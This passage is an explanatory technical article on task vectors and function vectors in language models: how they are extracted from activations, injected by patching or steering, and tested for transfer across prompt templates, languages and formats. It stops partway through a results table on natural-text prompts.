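# Transfer of task vectors across languages, modalities and prompt formats

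## What a task vector is and how it is extracted

A task vector is a list of a few thousand numbers read out of a language model while it processes examples of a task. Inserting the vector into the same model makes it do that task on a new input without the examples. Two research groups described such vectors at about the same time in 2023. Both could extract a vector while the model processed a prompt of antonym pairs, insert it while the model processed a single word, and often get that word's opposite.

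The vector might encode the relation "opposite of" in a form that the model can apply whatever the layout or language of the prompt. Or it might encode something much narrower, such as giving a one-word English opposite after an arrow. Testing the vector only in prompts like the one it came from can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The ability that these vectors reproduce is in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, documented it on a large scale in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, usually giving it between 10 and 100 examples. A prompt of this kind, much shortened, looks like this:

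> hot → cold, big → small, clean →

A capable model continues with "dirty". Each pair is a demonstration, "clean" is the query, and the arrow is a separator. Nothing in the prompt names the task, so the model must infer that it should give opposites somewhere between the first pair and the answer. A prompt with no demonstrations is a zero-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues still included a plain-language instruction in such prompts, but in work on task vectors they usually contain only the query and the separator ("clean →"), which gives the model almost no indication of the task.

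The term "task vector" has two meanings. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used it for the difference between a model's weights after and before further training on a task, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. This vector has one entry for every weight in the model, takes a training run to produce, and yields an edited model when added to the weights. Subtracting a vector produced by training on toxic comments cut GPT-2 Large's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, deliberately reused the name for their own vectors because they saw a similar motivation. Their kind comes from activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. From here on, "task vector" means only this kind.

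### The residual stream, attention heads and patching

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that both 2023 groups used, has 28 layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-J is 4,096 numbers long. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a plain sum: the token's initial vector plus the output of every layer so far. In symbols, the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

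$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that works on each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$ in that layer.

Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the last arrow of the example, each head assigns a weight to every token up to that point, mixes vectors derived from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream there. The model predicts the next word from this stream, so the task information in "hot → cold" and "big → small" must reach the last arrow, and only the heads can bring it there. Both extraction methods therefore use activations at the final token.

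Because the formula sums the heads' independent outputs, a researcher can isolate one head's output, average it over many prompts, or add it to another head's. The result is still a vector in the same space as the stream.

The other tool is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates with sentences about landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an internal activation. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the same activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every layer or head shows where the model stores the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

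For antonyms, the clean prompt could be the example above and the corrupted prompt could be "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", which swaps the labels so that the pairs are no longer antonyms. If patching an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run makes "dirty" more likely, that activation is sufficient to restore some of the behaviour. Testing whether it is *necessary* requires patching from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Here both prompts have the same words, arrows and layout, so patching cannot detect the effects of these features.

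### Copying the hidden state

Hendel and colleagues began with a guess about the structure of in-context learning, namely that it breaks into two steps. One step, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, without looking at the query. The other step, $f$, applies $\theta$ to the query $x$, without looking at the demonstrations:

$$T(S, x) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

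Here $T$ is the whole model. The hypothesis isn't trivially true, because in an ordinary run every layer at the last arrow has access to both the demonstrations and the query. Testing it therefore required separating the two steps.

They did so as follows. Take the demonstrations and end the prompt with an irrelevant word in place of the real query: "hot → cold, big → small, plum →". Run the model up to some middle layer $L$ and copy the entire residual stream at the last arrow. That copy is $\theta$, a hidden-state task vector, and it cannot contain anything about "clean", since "clean" was not in the prompt. Now start a fresh run on nothing but "clean →". When this run reaches layer $L$, overwrite the stream at the arrow with $\theta$, and let the remaining layers finish. They can't consult the demonstrations, which are no longer there. If the model still answers "dirty", the relevant information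 came through $\theta$. (An alternative, keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, performed poorly.)

The experiments covered 18 tasks, including alphabet exercises, translation and capital cities, in seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The split procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while runs on the query alone reached 10 to 20%.

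Results vary considerably around the average. On antonyms, GPT-J scored 78% with the demonstrations in view and 68% with the vector, but it already scored 43% on the bare query and arrow, so the vector added 25 points. For LLaMA 13B the same three figures were 80%, 74% and 19%, a gain of 55 points from the vector. On some tasks, accuracy fell much further when the vector replaced the demonstrations, from 100% to 46% for turning capitals into lowercase in GPT-J and from 76% to 26% for English-to-Spanish translation in Pythia 2.8B. In a few cases the vector did better than the full prompt. GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 86% of the time with demonstrations and 100% with the vector.

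One could object that all this shows only what a model does when it has no alternative. With the demonstrations deleted, later layers must use $\theta$ or guess. In an ordinary run they might go back to the demonstrations and ignore the arrow's stream. Hendel and colleagues met the objection with a test on conflicting tasks. They left the demonstrations of task A in the prompt and overwrote the stream at the last arrow with the vector of a different task B that takes the same inputs. The model then had evidence for A in plain view and an injected vector for B. In three such pairs it mostly did B:

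| Demonstrations in the prompt | Injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

This evidence comes from only three pairs of tasks, and in two of them about a fifth of the answers were wrong for task B, possibly because the demonstrations still pushed the model toward the other task. But the later layers had access to the demonstrations and mostly did not use them. For simple one-word tasks, the model seems to rely on the state at the last arrow.

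The task vector $\theta$ also depended little on which word pairs were in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. Whether $\theta$ is also stable across prompt layouts is a separate question.

### Summing the attention heads

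Copying a whole hidden state also copies any information at that position that is irrelevant to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted something more selective. They first tried a method similar to the one above, averaging the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and adding the average to zero-shot prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J. The model then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. This suggested that the average contained information about the task, so they looked for the attention heads that had put it there.

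Their recipe starts with averages. For a task $t$, collect a set $P_t$ of prompts with correct demonstrations, keeping only those that the model answers correctly. They used 100 prompts per task with ten demonstrations each, in a question-and-answer layout ("Q: hot", "A: cold"). For every head in the model, record the output at the last token and take the mean:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

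Next, make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations, so that no relation connects inputs and outputs any more. Call such a prompt $\tilde p$, and the set of them $\tilde P_t$. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ goes up. This is the head's causal indirect effect on that prompt:

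$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = P\!\left(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\right) - P\!\left(y \mid \tilde p\right)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10 after the scrambled pairs and 0.15 once a certain head has its average back. The head's effect there is 0.05. The mean over a task's corrupted prompts (25 per task), averaged again over the whole set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, is the average indirect effect:

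$$\mathrm{AIE}_{\ell j} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \Big[ \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \Big]$$

Finally, take the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads with the highest scores and add up their averages for the task in hand. The result is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{H}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The list of heads is the same for every task in a given model, and only the averages change. In GPT-J the list has 10 of the 448 heads, because gains levelled off on most tasks at about that number. For Llama 2 70B, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, Todd and colleagues used 100 of the 5,120 heads. Even the strongest head has a small effect on its own, raising the probability of the right answer by an average of about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

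The contents of the vector depend on this score, which has limitations. The most important one for transfer follows from the general limit on patching. The correct and corrupted prompts share one layout, so a head that encodes "antonym" and a head that encodes "antonym, in question-and-answer form" would help equally, and the score cannot distinguish them. Concept vectors, a later variant, instead use heads whose outputs group prompts by relation regardless of format. Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that have an effect only in combination.

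A single list of heads, chosen by averaging over tasks, can also include a head that helps on most tasks but hurts on the one at hand. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three small Pythia models on prompts where a hidden rule labels pairs of numbers A or B. Among the heads that responded to the demonstrations, some supported the right label and others worked against it. Deleting the harmful heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. One group of heads that hurt on a number rule helped on antonyms. Wang picked candidate heads by a different measure from the average indirect effect, so this doesn't show that the top ten in GPT-J include harmful heads, and Todd and colleagues found that much the same heads score highly in GPT-J from task to task.

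### Putting the vector back

Injecting a vector involves a position, a layer, and a choice between adding and replacing.

The vector is normally inserted at the last token. Hendel and colleagues replace the residual stream there with the vector, while Todd and colleagues add the vector to it. Replacement discards whatever the stream at the arrow had gathered by layer $L$, including anything about the query. The model can recover because the stream at the query's own position is unchanged, and heads in later layers can copy the query from there again. Replacement would make little sense for a function vector, because a sum of ten heads' outputs is only part of what the stream normally holds. The vector is therefore added, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v_t$, as if a few extra heads had written to that layer. (Adding each head's average output at the layer it came from works about as well.) Adding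 a vector to the stream to change the output is generally called steering.

How well a task vector works depends heavily on the layer. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer by trying different ones on a development set, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models. Todd and colleagues mostly inject function vectors about a third of the way up, at layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The effect of a function vector drops to almost nothing past roughly two thirds of the depth.

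Todd and colleagues conclude from that drop that the vector acts as a trigger, and that later layers then carry out the task. If the vector worked by making certain answer words more likely, it should work from any layer, including the last ones. They also give an argument from antonyms. Suppose the vector were a fixed offset $v$ between the representation of a word $w$ and that of its opposite $w'$. Then $w + v = w'$, and because the opposite of the opposite is the original word, $w' + v = w$. Together these give $2v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero and every word would be its own opposite. A fixed offset therefore can't produce antonyms, yet a single antonym vector does work, so the later layers must be computing something that depends on the word.

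Current methods add more settings to tune. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extract a function vector from a single prompt instead of averaging over many, and multiply it by a scale factor $\alpha$ before adding it. (They also find that the vector is close to a weighted sum of one part per demonstration.) They try a range of layers and scales and report the best accuracy, which isn't comparable with the accuracy from a layer fixed in advance. Tuning also requires labelled data. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives both 2023 methods 32 labelled validation examples for choosing layers or heads, about three times as many as the ten demonstrations in a typical prompt.

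### The first results

Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on two kinds of uninformative prompt, zero-shot prompts and prompts with ten shuffled demonstrations. The figures below are from 2023 and are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
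|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages count only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations. So 57.5% means that with the vector, GPT-J got a little over half of those queries right, not 57.5% of all antonyms and capitals. The filter seems to have raised the results very little, since GPT-J's curves were nearly the same without it. The measure is also lenient in that only the first token of a multi-token answer has to match.

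The shuffled-label results are less impressive because those prompts still contain the right kind of answer and the right layout, and the models got a third to a half of the queries right without the vector. The zero-shot results are a better guide to how much the vector itself contributes, and they vary widely by task. In a related set of runs on GPT-J, the vector for capital cities reached 83.2% and the one for past tenses only 19.7%. On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot averages were somewhat lower than on the original six, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

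The two 2023 papers leave open whether a function vector works better than a hidden state. Function vectors did far better in a comparison by Todd and colleagues, where adding the averaged residual stream to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J gave an accuracy of only 9.5%. But Hendel and colleagues overwrite the stream instead of adding to it, use a state from one prompt instead of an average, and pick the layer that does best. Any of these differences could account for the gap. The papers' headline numbers don't settle the question either, because they come from different layouts and tasks.

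### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The top heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, "cold" and "small" in the running example. This closely resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which earlier work had proposed as the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. At the last arrow of the example, it would find the earlier arrows and promote "cold" or "small", but copying alone can't produce the correct antonym, which isn't in the prompt. However, three of the ten top heads in GPT-J also scored highly on a standard test for induction, and it was unclear whether the top heads were distinct from induction heads.

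Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest, although heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score well above average on the other. They then disabled heads of each type by replacing their outputs with averages, leaving intact any head that belonged to both types. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads substantially reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations, and the difference between the effects of disabling the two types grew with model size.

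In training checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract mechanism, but this does not fully explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores stayed low throughout training.

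## What transfer can show about what a vector encodes

Suppose a researcher extracts a vector from English antonym pairs, adds it to a prompt that contains only "clean →", and gets "dirty". The vector could encode any of at least four things that would explain this result.

The vector might hold a *list of likely answer words*. It would then raise the probability of common opposites such as "cold", "small" and "dirty", and the query would determine which one the model picks. It might hold *the task in one format*, such as "antonym, multiple choice" or "antonym, one English word after an arrow". It might be a *trigger* that makes later layers run a procedure for finding opposites but contains no information about opposites itself. Or it might hold *the relation itself*, in a form the model could also use for other purposes, such as judging whether two words are opposites.

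Moving the vector to a new language, modality (a type of input, such as text or images) or prompt format can distinguish between some of these hypotheses. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a vector taken from English text prompts.

| Content of the vector | New template | New language | New modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answer words | Works if the same words are acceptable answers | English opposites, even in a French prompt | Works if the answers are still the same words |
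| Task in one format | Weak, or traces of the old format appear in the answer | English opposites, or no effect | Weak, or answers that suit the old prompt |
| Trigger | Works wherever later layers respond to it | French opposites, if one procedure serves both languages | Works if the image's content reaches the same procedure |
| Relation itself | Works | French opposites | Works |

Transfer experiments are good at detecting when a vector encodes a word list or a format-bound task. They are much worse at distinguishing a trigger from the relation itself, because those two hypotheses predict nearly the same results.

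### Invariance and equivariance

Two terms from mathematics describe how a vector depends on the prompt it came from. Write $v(r, \varphi)$ for the vector extracted for relation $r$ from prompts with surface form $\varphi$ (their layout, language and modality), and $E(v, q)$ for the model's output probabilities when $v$ is injected into a prompt $q$. Invariance means that changing the surface form of the source prompts changes neither the vector nor its effect:

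$$v(r, \varphi) \approx v(r, \varphi') \quad\text{and}\quad E\big(v(r, \varphi), q\big) \approx E\big(v(r, \varphi'), q\big)$$

Equivariance means that the effect changes along with the source. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 70B. The target prompt mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations and ended with the query "salty". A function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector from French antonym prompts raised the probabilities of the word pieces "su" and "dou", apparently the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", by 31 and 27 points. The target prompt was the same both times, so the difference in language came from the vector. This matches the prediction in the table for a task in one format.

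Invariance here refers only to changes in the source prompt. If a vector produces Spanish answers in Spanish prompts and English answers in English prompts, regardless of which prompts it came from, its effect is invariant and the target prompt sets the language. One half of the definition can also hold without the other, because two quite different vectors can have the same effect.

### Testing the list of answer words

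The word-list hypothesis is the easiest to test because a transformer can already turn vectors into words. Its last step, the decoder $D$, converts the final residual stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In 2023 Todd and colleagues applied this step directly to function vectors from GPT-J. The vector for plurals decoded to plural nouns such as "cards" and "stocks", and the one for capitals to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest opposition in general more than specific answers. The English-to-French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments.

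So some function vectors do contain something like a list of answers. To see whether the list was enough, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decoded to the same words. They took the decoded distribution of a task's vector, kept only the $k$ most probable words, and called the result $Q_{tk}$. Then they searched for a vector that decodes to it:

$$\hat v_{tk} = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{v} \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{tk},\, D(v)\big)$$

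CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. The match was almost perfect in every case. They then added the rebuilt vectors to zero-shot prompts:

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
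| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words clearly don't explain why the vector works for antonyms, capitalisation and translation. The original past-tense vector was too weak for the comparison to mean much. The words recover about half of the original accuracy for plurals and about 70% for country capitals. The capitals result makes sense because GPT-J already associates France with Paris, so a push towards capital cities plus the word "France" may be nearly enough. For antonyms, a push towards "cold" and "small" doesn't help the model find the opposite of "clean".

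The last column doesn't support the word list, even though the rebuilt antonym vector recovers most of the original's performance. GPT-J's residual stream has only 4,096 numbers, so a vector that has to match 50,000 probabilities has little freedom left and may work simply because it is close to the original. The result for capitals is stranger, because using more words made the vector worse. Both of those figures varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points). Models also usually normalise the stream before decoding it. If that happened here, the procedure fixes the direction of the rebuilt vector but not its length, and a vector of the wrong length may steer badly. For both reasons, the percentages are best treated as rough.

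Even for capitals, the original vector does more than promote the words on its decoded list. When Todd and colleagues added it to a prompt about South Africa, the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, about a 110-fold increase in probability. "London", which is on the decoded list, rose by 1.3, or less than fourfold. Other South African cities rose nearly as much as Pretoria. Promoting a fixed list of words can't produce this pattern, because the words that gain most depend on the query.

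*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the decoding on 12 tasks in six newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It computed the vectors differently, as the average residual stream with demonstrations minus the average without them. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy decoded to unrelated fragments, and correct answers made up on average only 0.3 to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model. Fitting a correction for each layer before decoding barely changed this. None of these tests would detect a list stored in a form that only the middle layers can use, though such a list would be hard to tell apart from a trigger.

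### The argument from transfer

The usual case for the relation itself goes like this:

1. A vector extracted in one setting makes the model do the task in another.
2. The two settings share no surface features, only the relation.
3. So the vector encodes the relation.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the relation reaches the answer through the vector and not through the new prompt or the later layers.

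Premise 1 can fail because the new prompt supplies the content missing from the vector. All of Nadaf's templates name the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is" or "antonym({X}) =". A vector that contributed only "answer now, in one word" might raise accuracy on such prompts. The accuracy of the unsteered model also predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. Nadaf plausibly infers that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has, but this leaves open how much the vector, rather than the prompt, specified the task. Harder tests include bare zero-shot prompts and the natural-text prompts that Todd and colleagues used, most of which give no hint of the task.

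The concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts, but they worked in prompts that already contained examples of the relation alongside a competing task. When those prompts were in Spanish, a concept vector extracted from English antonyms pushed the model towards the Spanish opposite. Here the vector strengthened a relation already in the prompt, and the prompt supplied the language.

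Premise 2 is rarely true as stated. Two English templates share a language, a vocabulary, an answer length and often a colon or arrow at the end. A format-bound vector would still work after any change that preserves the format features it depends on, and nobody knows in advance which features those are.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, looked for task vectors in Llama 3.2 3B. They took prompts with five demonstrations of one task and overwrote the activations at the demonstrations' answer tokens with averages from a different task. They counted transfer when the model then did the different task. Transfer occurred in 94% of trials with capitalising as the source and repeating a word as the target, but only 7 of 56 task pairs reached 50%. Transfer was 0% between two versions of capitalising, one of which ended its answers with a full stop. They conclude that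 these activations encode a template for the output, not an abstract task.

The full-stop result is weaker evidence than it looks. Both versions capitalise the word, so if the paper's general scoring rule applied here, only dropping the full stop could count as transfer. A score of zero would then mean that the source's answer format failed to carry over, which fits poorly with a theory about answer formats. Another comparison in the paper fits the theory better. Moving activations between two versions of a sentiment task, one with the labels "positive" and "negative" and the other with "good" and "bad", gave 95 to 100% transfer, so the choice of label words apparently moved with the activations.

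Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the vector could be a trigger. Todd and colleagues themselves compare function vectors to references in a computer program. A program can call a sorting routine from a hundred places by its address, and the address contains nothing about sorting. The vector's effect drops at late layers, and Nadaf finds that steering works best from early layers (layer 11 of 32 on average for antonyms in the base Llama model). Both findings are evidence against a word list, but they don't distinguish a trigger from a vector that holds the relation, because that vector would also need later layers to apply the relation to "clean".

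If one vector produces antonyms in several formats and the prompts don't give the task away, then later layers must use some of the same machinery to find antonyms in all of those formats. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the vector itself encodes how to find antonyms, because it would hold even if the vector only selected that machinery. It would still be a finding about abstraction in the model.

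### Four kinds of evidence

Most transfer claims rest on changed behaviour, meaning that the model does the task when a researcher injects the vector. This is a stricter test than showing that activations contain information about the task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify which of 14 tasks a Gemma 3 model was doing. The probes succeeded at nearly every token of the prompt. But when the researchers patched activations from those tokens into zero-shot prompts, only the activations from the final colon before the answer reliably restored the task.

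Their result also helps to explain the title of Cheng and Zhang's paper. Cheng and Zhang got no transfer from overwriting any single position in any of 28 layers, but they tried only the last demonstration token and the first query token, not the final token of the prompt.

What changed behaviour misses is which part of the vector did the work. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the basic argument. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, adding $v$ changes the model's output scores $o$ by roughly

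$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each score is to each number in the residual stream. If some vector $v_0$ has $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and no test of outputs can choose between them. Since $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, a component that is idle in one setting may matter in another, which is a good reason to test a vector in many settings.

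Their experiments concern traits such as formality and politeness, not tasks. For each trait they extracted two vectors by different methods, and the pairs had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32. The texts produced with the two vectors differed in the measured traits by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. But this compares the two steered models only with each other, so the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

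*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Two vectors can share a component and still have a low cosine. Suppose each vector is the sum of a relation part and a format part orthogonal to it, and the format part is three times as long. Two antonym vectors from unrelated formats then have a cosine of $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, although their relation parts are identical. This is still well above chance, since two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. An antonym vector and a capitals vector from the same format have a cosine of $9/10 = 0.9$. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They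 argue that a shared abstract component should be visible in the cosine, but it would hardly show if the format part were long enough.

Cosine similarity also predicts behaviour poorly. In Nadaf's data, the task a vector came from explained 40 to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy. Adding the cosine similarity between the source and target templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

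*Overlap of heads* shows whether the same attention heads matter in both settings. It needs a baseline, such as the overlap with randomly sampled heads that Yin and Steinhardt used. Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from one format into corrupted prompts of another in Llama 3.1 70B. When they patched from English into French prompts, four of the five strongest heads were among the model's standard top five function-vector heads, whereas two random sets of five would almost never share any. When they patched from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts, only one or two of the strongest heads were in the standard set, and even the strongest head raised the right answer's probability by no more than 0.02.

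However, overlap between the attention heads used for two prompts is weak evidence about what those heads encode. Todd and colleagues use one list of ten heads for every task in GPT-J, so the same heads could carry "antonym" in one prompt and "capital city" in another. Two formats could also use different heads that write the same vector.

The fourth kind of evidence is *damage when the direction is removed*. To remove a direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the residual stream that lies along it:

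$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1. If a direction extracted from English prompts is removed and French antonyms suffer, the model was using something along that direction in French too. Injection can't show this, because it tests only whether a vector is sufficient. Nor can it rule out other routes to the same output, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

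Removal tests can also miss causes. If two causes are each enough to produce an outcome, removing one changes nothing, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes such redundancy as ubiquitous in neural networks. Cheng and Zhang encountered this redundancy in their experiments. Adding noise at the last demonstration token did no damage at any layer, although overwriting all the demonstrations' answers together could switch the model to another task.

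An intervention on one property can also damage others. *Representation in large language models* discusses Harding's check for this, which is that a probe for another property should still work after the intervention. For antonyms, a researcher would remove the antonym direction and check whether probes can still read the prompt's language and layout. If they can't, the vector probably encodes both the relation and the format.

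### Controls for a transfer claim

A transferred vector's accuracy is hard to interpret without at least four comparisons. Running the target prompt with *no vector* shows how well the model does from the prompt alone. A *vector from another task* shows whether any task vector would have helped, for example by making the model answer in one word. For antonyms, the best choice is probably a synonym vector, because the synonym task takes the same inputs and gives similar kinds of answers. A *random vector of equal length* shows whether the change comes merely from disturbing the residual stream. The lengths must match because larger disturbances tend to have larger effects. A *vector extracted in the target setting* shows how well steering can work there.

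The last comparison matters most when transfer looks weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy on a French prompt is 5% with no vector, 38% with the English antonym vector and 60% with a French one. The English vector then recovers this share of the possible gain:

$$\frac{38 - 5}{60 - 5} = 0.6$$

If the French vector had reached only 40%, the same 38% would be almost complete transfer. When the target's own vector performs barely better than no vector, the ratio becomes unstable and the experiment provides little evidence about transfer.

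Each comparison vector also needs the same tuning as the vector under test. Nadaf tries eight or more steering strengths at many layers and reports the best accuracy. A random vector tested at only one setting is at a disadvantage against a task vector tested at dozens.

Cheng and Zhang ran controls for the move from capitalising to word repetition. The real activations gave 95% in that run, while activations from a random source and noise of matched size both gave 0%. Shuffling the real activations among positions still gave 55%. So the effect depended on the activations' content, but only partly on their order.

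## From one prompt template to another, and from examples to instructions

The smallest change of format keeps the demonstrations and alters only the labels and punctuation around them. Todd and colleagues extracted their function vectors from prompts laid out as "Q: hot" and "A: cold". In 2023 they tested the same vectors in GPT-J on 20 other templates, including "Input: hot Output: cold", "text: hot label: cold", "x: hot f(x): cold" and a plain arrow. None of these templates names the task, so their wording gave the model no hint that it should produce an opposite. Averages over the six main tasks were as follows:

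| Template | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Q:", "A:") | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| 20 others | 6.2% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 76.2% |

Todd and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar. That seems fair for the shuffled-label prompts, where the vector added 44 points in the new templates and 52 in the original one. In zero-shot prompts, it added 34 points in the new templates and 52 in the original, so about a third of the effect disappeared when only the labels and punctuation changed.

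Zero-shot accuracy also varied much more in the new templates, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points against 1.7 in the original template, so the vector must have worked much better in some templates than in others. It's hard to say why without extracting a vector from each new template for comparison. Part of the original vector might depend on "Q:" and "A:", or GPT-J might handle some of the templates badly whatever vector it receives. The shuffled-label prompts slightly support the second explanation, because GPT-J did somewhat worse on them in the new templates even without a vector.

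Nadaf made that comparison in 2026. For each of 12 tasks, he extracted a vector from each of eight templates and tested it in the other seven. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors were 74% accurate both in their own template and in the others. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% for capital cities and from 89% to 79% for past tenses. The largest fall was for English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%, which Nadaf traces to a few templates that yielded weak vectors to begin with. In all six models, vectors that were less accurate in their own template also tended to be less accurate in others (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93).

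Template style made no measurable difference to transfer. Nadaf sorted the templates into sentences ("The opposite of hot is"), symbols ("antonym(hot) ="), questions and formal statements. In base Llama, transfer averaged 42.4% within a style and 43.8% between styles.

These results look better than those from GPT-J, but Nadaf's templates all name the task. He also tuned the layer and steering strength, while Todd and colleagues used one layer and no scaling. He computed his vectors by subtracting activations on prompts without demonstrations from activations on prompts with them, which probably also cancels some of the template's contribution. Function vectors are computed without this subtraction, so they keep any format information that their attention heads add.

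### Sentences in natural text

All 20 of the GPT-J templates end in a label or symbol that calls for an answer, so a vector that only encodes "give one English opposite after a marker" could work in all of them. To rule this out, Todd and colleagues also inserted words into ordinary sentences and let GPT-J continue, adding the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token it generated. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within five tokens.

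| Prompt | Antonym, no vector | Antonym | English to French | Past tense | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
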